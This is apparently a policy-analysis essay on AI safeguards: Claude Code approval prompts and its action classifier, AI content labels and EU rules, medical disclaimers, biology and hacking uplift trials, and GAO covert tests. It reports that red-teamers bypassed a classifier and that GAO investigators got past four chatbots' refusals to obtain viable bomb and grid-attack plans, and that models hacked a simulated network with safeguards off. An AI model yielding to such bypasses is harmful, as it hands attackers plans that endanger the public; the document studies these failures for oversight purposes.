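Programmers who use AI agents know much more about computers than the average hospital employee, and they see many more warnings. Anthropic designed Claude Code to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

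Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

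The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation during the session could explain this decline, but it can't explain most of the misses, because the testers missed more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may already have been used to such prompts from earlier work. The dangerous prompt also differed from the routine ones only in its text, and Internet Explorer's phishing warning had failed partly because it looked like a routine warning.

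Real users might do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, like the people who clicked through certificate warnings because they felt safe in a laboratory. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported a change it was making to its product.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of the people who use the command-line version have written rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command. These are mostly honest people with enough skill to remove a safeguard that annoys them. Removing it leaves them, and anyone whose data the agent can reach, without its protection.

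In August 2026, Anthropic made a different safeguard the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. A classifier now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past it, and 7% of them still succeeded after Anthropic strengthened it.

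Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they were doing.

### Applying the findings to chatbots

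The browser studies are most relevant when the risk falls on the person asking, as when someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. That person wants to avoid the harm, so a prominent, infrequent warning has a good chance of working, even if they don't fully understand it. Someone thinking about self-harm is a harder case because, although the warning is for their benefit, they may want the outcome it describes.

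We can't use the share of browser users who turned back to estimate how many malicious users a warning would stop, because people planning a fraud intend the harm, and it falls on somebody else. A warning that the company may close their account or report them could still deter some. In Lain's follow-up, emails about consequences worked as well as training did, but those employees had jobs to lose and an employer who knew their names, so they had much more to fear than someone with a throwaway account.

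A refusal more closely resembles the error page that a browser shows when an attack is certain, which gives the user no way to proceed. Chrome also removed the choice to proceed past certificate errors on some sites with important private data, such as PayPal and Google. In 2013, users could not bypass about 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Habituation doesn't weaken such a barrier, because it works whether or not anyone reads it. False alarms still do damage by sending people elsewhere. Some participants in *Crying Wolf* asked for a different browser, and the engineer whose repair was blocked similarly finished it with an open-weight model.

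## Experiments on labels, disclaimers and friction in AI products

An AI content label, like a browser's phishing warning, leaves the decision to the person who sees it. But the phishing warning means that a site is probably dangerous, while the AI label means only that someone made or altered the content with AI. Labels could therefore mislead people who use them to judge whether a post is true, since a labelled picture may illustrate a true story and a real photograph with a false caption gets no label.

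### Labels and belief

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested AI image labels on 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Everyone judged the same 24 social media posts, twelve with AI images and twelve with human-made ones. Half the posts in each set made a false claim. A control group saw no labels, and another group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the remaining participants, a third of the labelling was wrong, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

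Participants rejected false claims that came with an AI image 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% of the time if it didn't. The label cut mistakes by about a sixth, from 17.9% to 15.1%.

Labels also caused mistakes. The table compares everyone who saw labels with the control group. Its figures are approximate changes for a typical participant and post, calculated from the coefficients of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' statistical model.

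| Image | Claim | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | False | Up about 3 percentage points |
| AI | True | Down about 5 points |
| Human-made | False | Down about 3 points |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

For false claims, the labels did about as much harm as good. On these figures, labels would lead people to believe more false posts if fewer than about half of those posts used AI images. That could easily be the case, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe deceptively cropped photos and photos taken out of context as still a pressing problem. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none.

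Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, taking it as a sign that the claim was false. They don't seem to have thought harder about every post, or even about the labelled ones, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues had considered possible. They knew their task was to spot false claims, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling through a feed. People who spend only a few seconds on each post might rely on the shortcut more, or might not notice the label at all.

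### Do people trust unlabelled content more?

Pennycook and colleagues found what they called an implied truth effect in research on fact-check warnings. When some false posts carry a warning, people find the posts without one more believable because they assume those posts have passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, so clearer instructions may not prevent it.

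The evidence that AI labels create an implied truth effect, making unlabelled posts seem more believable, is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people believed more false claims with human-made images when other posts had AI labels. But the labels may instead have drawn people's attention to AI fakes and away from older kinds of deception. Altay and Gilardi, whose study Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, put AI labels on news headlines and found no effect on unlabelled ones. The labels made people trust the labelled headlines less, even true ones, because people assumed that AI had written them entirely.

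Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed the same profiles either to AI or to a human. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles, which suggests that people respond to the contrast between AI and human content. A social media feed in which some posts have AI labels is a similar mixture.

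If AI labels have an implied truth effect, it helps anyone who can keep a label off a fake. Participants who saw faulty labelling still relied on it, and they believed more false claims with AI images than participants who saw accurate labelling did. Part of that difference arose because the unlabelled fakes carried no warning, so the results for human-made images are better evidence of implied truth.

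People relied on the labels without having much confidence in them. Among participants who saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, although every AI image had one. The question itself may have suggested this to them. Even so, three quarters of the people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

### Persuasion, sharing and trust

A label can change what people think of a message without making it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

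The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. If the label weakened the argument at all, it probably did so by less than a fifth. It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Of the participants who saw the label, 95% believed that AI was the author, so they had noticed it.

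The study's design favoured the messages in some ways. The label described the model as an expert, which may have offset people's distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers who were persuaded hadn't necessarily been deceived. Even so, the result casts doubt on the hope that labels will make AI propaganda less persuasive, because propaganda can consist of accurate statements chosen to favour one side.

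Gallegos and colleagues also found that the label's effect didn't depend on education, experience with AI tools or knowledge of the policy, so there was no sign that it protected unskilled readers more than skilled ones. Older people, however, responded about three points less favourably to a message with an AI label than to one with a human label.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that people thought a text was less accurate when it had an AI label, but that the label otherwise had limited effects. Whether the text argued for one side or gave both made no significant difference.

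*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which labels about AI origin and warnings that a post could mislead both reduced belief in misleading posts. The AI-origin labels did little to change whether people intended to engage with a post, while the warnings were better at discouraging sharing. The warnings are also much harder to apply, because somebody has to examine a post to decide that it is misleading, whereas software can automatically record that an AI system made an image.

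Labels also disadvantage honest people. *Unspectacular Feed* describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that others trusted people less when they disclosed their use of AI, whether they did so voluntarily or because they had to. Someone who uses AI for a harmless illustration and admits it may therefore seem less trustworthy than someone who uses it to deceive and keeps quiet.

### What it takes to remove a label

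A visible label is the easiest kind to remove, because anyone with basic editing skills can see where it is and whether they have removed it. Often there is no label to remove. Höltervennhoff and colleagues reported in 2025 that most social media platforms relied on users to declare realistic AI content, unless it was made with the platforms' own tools. A deceiver needs no skill to avoid that kind of label, because they can simply not declare the content.

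Signed metadata can record which tool made a file and how people edited it. The signature lets software detect changes to the record, but if the whole record is missing, there is no signature to check. This can happen by accident, for instance when someone shares the file through a platform that doesn't support the metadata standard. Missing metadata is therefore very weak evidence that a human made the file.

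A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. Removing it means altering the words, sound or pixels, and people can't tell by looking whether they have succeeded. This generally takes more skill or a specialised tool, although Bengio and colleagues report that relatively simple editing can be enough. If one skilled person shares a removal tool, others can use it without that skill, as with a shared chatbot bypass. People who run an open-weight model privately may be able to switch off the marking, so that there is nothing to remove.

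The European Commission's Code of Practice accepts that no single technique is good enough in most cases. Companies that sign it agree to use both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and text in document files. Text that people can copy and paste can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The Code requires a watermark in passages longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, but acknowledges that it may be less reliable there than in very long texts. Many scam messages and social media posts are shorter than 200 tokens.

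According to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, the Code's signatories must preserve existing metadata marks where feasible when their systems transform a file. Their terms and conditions must also forbid users from intentionally stripping metadata. This ban may deter a business with a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous fraudster.

### The EU's rules in force

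The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act now apply in full. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, but *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, explains that the substance of the transparency duties did not change.

Providers, which develop AI systems, are responsible for the machine-readable marks and for telling people they are dealing with an AI. Deployers, which use the systems, are responsible for the visible labels and must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) lists standard editing, such as correcting spelling, among the exceptions. AI text also needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

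About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Companies that don't sign have to show the authorities that their own measures are adequate. Anthropic signed and began watermarking Claude's output worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*), so a rule made for Europe can affect users elsewhere.

Since 2 December, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, rather than only requiring labels on the images. A label would do little for the victims, who are harmed even if every viewer knows that the picture is fake. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI output.

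### Disclosure in the 2026 US midterms

American election campaigns offer some evidence of how often people disclose AI use when rules are patchy. No federal law requires political advertisers to disclose it. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that applied to political ads, most commonly requiring a disclaimer on deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

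The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October. Campaigns and other groups had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 on the AI ads it found in 2024. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the videos had no disclosure.

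The true share without disclosure may be higher, because the project found some AI ads by searching for disclaimers and so was more likely to miss ads without them. Its earlier count, reported in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), covered 164 ads. Those without a disclaimer made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, so on average they cost about 60% more than ads with one. This suggests that the sponsors who left out disclaimers could have afforded legal advice.

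Much of this was probably legal. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a picture of a handshake, and state laws differ in what they cover. But some of the videos were plainly deceptive in form. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico delivering a made-up monologue on God and gender.

State laws haven't solved the problem, Goldin (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. Oregon officials investigated whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who ran for Congress, had broken a two-year-old disclosure law with videos posted on social media. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, called the investigation a test case. Lockwood had already lost the primary when OPB published its report in July, so a penalty would come too late to inform primary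 voters.

Better compliance might not protect voters much. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false information in an ad may influence voters even when they recognise it as AI. Gallegos and colleagues similarly found that people who believed an AI label were still persuaded. Ridout also worried that some voters would respond to AI ads by refusing to believe anything.

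### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often chatbots tell people who ask medical questions that the chatbot is not a doctor. They put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

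The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions.

Sharma and colleagues also asked the models to interpret 1,500 medical images. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure seems to leave out Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to 27% of its answers about mammograms, 69% about chest X-rays and 26% about skin images. Averaging all four 2025 models gives about 10%, which is still lower than in 2023.

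An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor didn't count, although it may be more useful because it gives the person something to do. Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through the developer interface, so they would have missed any standing notice in a chatbot's app.

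Models that diagnosed the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, so the need for disclaimers may have fallen along with their number. Sharma and colleagues conclude the opposite, because people are more likely to mistake a fluent and confident answer for one that a clinician has approved. Deciding between these views would require knowing what patients do after reading an answer with or without a disclaimer, but they measured only what the models wrote.

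The old disclaimers may have achieved little. Like an AI label, "I am not a doctor" describes the source of an answer, and the labels tested by Gallegos and colleagues didn't make people less receptive to the message. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, which would encourage habituation. Their proposal to vary disclaimers with the seriousness of the case seems more promising, because a caution that appears mainly when the danger is high gives the user some information.

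People with medical training already know that a chatbot can be wrong about a drug interaction, so they learn little from a disclaimer. The disclaimer is meant for people who can't check the answer themselves, but they can't judge from a general warning whether a particular answer is wrong. Their only safe response is to ask someone else, which may not be possible for those who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't easily see a doctor.

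### Making people think before they accept an answer

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues studied "cognitive forcing functions", a kind of friction that pushes people to reason for themselves when an AI is advising them. One example is asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The aim is to reduce overreliance, which means accepting the AI's advice even when it is wrong.

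Buçinca and colleagues found that these forcing functions reduced overreliance significantly more than the simpler approach of showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation. People can easily skim an explanation or take it as another reason to agree, but someone who has already committed to an answer will notice if the AI's is different.

The benefit went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking. This suggests that a forced pause works mainly for people who are willing to use it, so it may do little for someone who just wants to be finished. It doesn't show that the pause helped those who needed it least. Need for cognition isn't the same as skill, since a tired expert may not want to think and a beginner may enjoy it. The larger benefit also doesn't show that these people relied on the AI less to begin with.

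This makes it hard to extend the result to milder kinds of friction. A reminder to take a break, or a note that an answer may be wrong, lets people carry on without producing any reasoning of their own. A request for confirmation does too, which may be one reason the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. Testers might catch more if the prompt asked them to describe what the command would do, but this would take much more of their time.

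People may not put up with that burden. Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A company competing for users has a reason to leave out a step that improves their decisions but annoys them. Users who can switch off such a step often will, as most Claude Code users had done with at least some of its permission checks.

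## Trials of what AI gives unskilled users and what refusals take away

A refusal can only take away help the user couldn't have got elsewhere, so its effect depends on the size of this extra help, called uplift (u in the formula for the harm a safeguard prevents). Researchers usually measure uplift by giving some people AI and others only the internet. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison in its trials of bioweapons planning because it is "the most easily accessible alternative". Many of these trials use models with some or all of their safeguards switched off, so they measure how much help companies could withhold but provide little evidence of how well companies withhold it.

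### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours each weekday on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Nobody taught them how to do these tasks, which model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

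The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had expected many more people to finish. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had too, predicting that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it.

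Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it might have made no difference or even lowered the success rate. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

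The models were less useful than expected from their scores on biology tests. They often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning, and beginners may not know enough to spot these errors or ask good follow-up questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

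Some of this may reflect the participants' lack of skill with AI. Two fifths of the AI group never gave a model an image, although the models could interpret them. One of the people who ran the trial warns in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that such studies may understate what AI can do in the real world, because users can take a long time to learn to use it well. But participants who used AI more were no more successful at cell culture, so practice alone might not have made much difference.

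The trial also left out parts of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so we can't tell whether AI would have helped with those steps. They also couldn't ask for help by email or on a forum, as a real attacker might.

### Biology questions at a computer

AI helped beginners much more when the work was entirely on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of difficult questions and problems. Ten novices, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions. They switched between AI and internet-only research from one task to the next, so each person's results could be compared across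 the two conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single coding task, either with or without AI.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure in those words. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. At 5% accuracy, a person gets one answer right for every 19 wrong. At 17%, a person gets one right for about every five wrong, which is nearly four times the odds. The two measures differ more when success is more common. A rise from 50% to 80%, for example, is an odds ratio of 4 but only 1.6 times the accuracy.

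Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

AI raised scores on every set except a long virology problem, where people without AI scored 58% and people with it 53%, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest AI didn't help here because they had given everyone the key research paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of AI's value to beginners is in finding the right source, and people who already have that source lose less when AI refuses.

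On most of the questions, the models alone did better than the novices using them. The novices therefore did not get all the help the models could give, and the same may have happened in the laboratory.

### Did safeguards get in the novices' way?

Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards, and 89.6% had "little difficulty" getting sensitive information, according to the abstract. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous uses in realistic situations. If that were true, it would count heavily against the filter claim, because the people getting past the safeguards were beginners.

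The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Nobody asked the participants about safeguards. After each task they wrote free-form notes, with suggested questions such as where they had got stuck and when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating. Another AI system searched the notes for complaints about refusals or safety filters, and found them for 10.4% of the people with AI. The remaining 89.6% includes anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it, and anyone who never asked for something a model would refuse. The paper's main text describes the result more accurately, as "no indication of difficulty".

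The AI system that read the notes may also have made mistakes. It applied the label "LLM refusal" to 25% of the people with AI and to 22% of the people without it, who had no model to refuse them. Either it often misread the notes or the label meant something other than its name suggests.

The participants also had no harmful purpose to reveal, because they were answering test questions. Many of these were multiple-choice, and a model that answered them may have been doing what its developer intended. The GAO's testers, who sought attack plans, did meet refusals at first. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience evaluating models and writing prompts, so they may have been better at bypassing safeguards than the word "novice" implies.

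When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on the long virology problem without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who met such a refusal could have tried another model, since the study's software offered models from several companies. That would support a different criticism of safeguards, that one company's refusals achieve little while its competitors' models still answer.

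The study shows that beginners with several chatbots from mid-2025 could get help with advanced biology, and that few of them complained about safeguards. We can't infer from it how a malicious beginner would have fared, especially against later safeguards such as Fable 5's classifiers. A better test, which none of the trials in this section ran, would randomly give some people a model with its safeguards on and others the same model with them off.

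Zhang and colleagues also say that a plausible but wrong answer often works better than a refusal, because a refusal prompts determined people to look elsewhere, but they didn't run an experiment to compare the two. Deliberately wrong answers would mislead legitimate researchers who received them by mistake and give users less reason to trust the model's other answers.

### How much a refusal takes from beginners

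We can now replace one of the invented numbers in the worked example. The safeguard there stopped 720 unskilled malicious users, which prevented 0.72 incidents, assuming those users had no other source of help. The table shows how many of those 0.72 incidents would still be prevented if refused users turned to the internet and AI helped as much as it did in the trials.

| Estimate of uplift | u | Incidents prevented among unskilled users |
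|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, low end | 0.74 | −0.25 |
| Hong and colleagues, central estimate | 1.42 | 0.21 |
| Hong and colleagues, high end | 2.62 | 0.45 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| No other source of help | Very large | 0.72 |

The first figure is negative because AI would be worse than the internet in that case, so a refusal would send people to something better. With the central laboratory estimate, the refusals lose about 70% of their effect on unskilled users. The safeguard's total reduction in incidents falls from 21% to 12% if we leave the skilled group as it was, or to 17% with the estimate from the computer tasks. The number of false refusals stays the same.

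Both estimates are poor proxies for how much AI raises a malicious person's chance of causing harm. Answering a virology question correctly is far from carrying out an attack. The laboratory estimate applies to a typical single task, but an attack takes many steps, and small gains can multiply. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be nearly six times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of such a large effect. Its estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, though this was very uncertain.

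The internet may also be the wrong comparison now, because a user refused by one chatbot can choose another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial of whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. However, the trial had only a few participants and one outlying result, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It also involved no laboratory work.

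### Trials with trained scientists

Anthropic has tested 2026 models with people who have much more training and described the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience to write a complete virology protocol in 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of mistake, any of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed made an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the ten people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

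Small differences between these groups may not mean much. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than people using the newer Opus 4.6, possibly because the Opus 4.5 group had four days for the task instead of three. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 mistakes, so the biologists added little or nothing to its performance.

Anthropic ran further exercises for Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. In one, six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. However, the exercise had no comparison group without AI,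 and with only six teams, one or two unusually good generalists could explain the result.

Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and a heavy user of AI, planned a catastrophic biological attack using a version of the model without safeguards. They reported moderate to high uplift for most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate chemistry exercise, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. Anthropic also reports that users with more expertise got more capability out of the model.

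These trials probably exaggerate how much a refusal would take away today. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were far weaker. If Claude refuses to help a scientist in 2026, the scientist can use other models from 2026.

### Does help for experts matter more?

There is a good case for worrying more about what AI gives experts than about what it gives beginners. Experts can recognise a model's mistakes, and Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has helped trained researchers more than it helped the novices they studied. Experts should therefore benefit from a new model first, and by the time a trial finds that beginners can use it to do something dangerous, experts may have been able to do so for years. Past attackers have also tended to have training. People with graduate degrees ran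 the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

Even a small uplift can be dangerous if the user already has a fair chance of success. In the worked example without a safeguard, AI adds 0.64 incidents by giving all 900 unskilled users an uplift of 3.4. It would add as many by making the 100 skilled users only 15% more likely to succeed.

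The counterargument is that there are far more beginners. If the example had 9,000 unskilled malicious users instead of 900, they would cause 6.4 more incidents with AI than without it, which is more than the skilled group would cause in total. How the two groups compare therefore depends on how many malicious beginners there are and how often they succeed, and we have no good estimates of either.

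Anthropic's results also suggest that "expert" and "novice" are too crude as categories. Experts who tested Mythos Preview said it helped most where they knew least, although one warned that people may simply fail to notice its errors outside their own field. The generalists who beat the plant-disease specialists were novices in one sense, but they had PhDs in biology and worked with an AI expert. People may gain most if they have enough training to use the answers but lack one or two specialised skills.

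This matters for safeguards because such people can make dangerous requests look like ordinary research. The safeguard in the worked example stops few skilled users. If they gain more from AI than beginners do, a trial that measures uplift only in beginners will miss most of the harm the safeguard fails to prevent.

Trials with experts are harder to run because, according to the METR post, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is to create something new. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. None of Anthropic's expert trials tested whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

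### Hacking

A model can carry out a hacking attack itself, whereas in biology a person still has to follow its instructions by hand. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describes a test in which three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network. The network was designed to be secure and had no deliberately planted way in.

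GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network without human help. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The models had some advantages that a real attacker might not. Their safeguards against hacking were turned off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start.

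No people took part, so this wasn't an uplift trial, but it suggests that a refusal could deny a would-be hacker far more help than it would deny a would-be bioweapon maker. A beginner with a search engine would almost certainly have failed to break into that network, and one who fell back on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have failed too.

Other tests allow a rough estimate of u for someone who uses the older GPT-5.6 Sol when GPT-6 Astra refuses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how often each model completed attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 14%. Their success rates were 30% and 15% on the medium challenges, and 39% and 17% on the hard ones. On these figures, u is between 2 and 4.5, so a refusal that sent someone back to GPT-5.6 Sol would cut their chance of success by half to nearly four fifths. Neither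 model solved any challenge in the hardest category, so a refusal would make no difference there.

When a model can do all the work, a user's own skill matters less, so stopping unskilled users becomes more valuable. If AI gave everyone in the worked example the same 5% chance of causing an incident, and refused users had no other source of help, the 900 unskilled users would cause 45 of the 50 expected incidents. The safeguard would then prevent 73% of the total instead of 21%. Skill would still matter somewhat, because real crimes also require things that the test left out, such as choosing a victim and collecting the money without being caught.

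There is much less evidence about how people hack with AI's help. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year and compared the novice's results with those of 29 people who had entered a hacking competition the year before. The novice may have been unusually able or motivated, so the study can't show how much AI helps beginners in general.

A refusal also takes away less as other models improve. The AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete another of the institute's simulated attacks, a 32-step intrusion that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best models at hacking by 6 to 10 months. The institute later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that open-weight models might not match the latest advances as quickly.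 If they do, a refusal to help with hacking delays an attacker by months, and its value depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in that time.

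## Tests of how hard safeguards are to bypass

How much help AI safeguards withhold in practice depends on the time and skill people need to bypass them. In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested this on the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

### GAO's covert tests

GAO chose two scenarios after talking to experts. One was a homemade bomb that would cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. Investigators ran the test once with each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO hasn't revealed which chatbot produced which plan, so we can't tell from the results which company's safeguards are strongest.

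*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the GAO report, describes the investigators' procedure. They opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with ready-made prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a US government agency), the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then wrote each new message in response to the chatbot's last answer. They had decided to end a test once a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

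Each chatbot took less than half that long. All four triggered safeguards along the way, such as refusing requests or removing information, but GAO says it got round these with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". Both bomb plans named a particular building, date and time, and both grid plans named particular substations.

GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out. To judge this, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies. They also located the materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited the suggested sites. They didn't build anything, and Brinsa notes that they couldn't verify every step.

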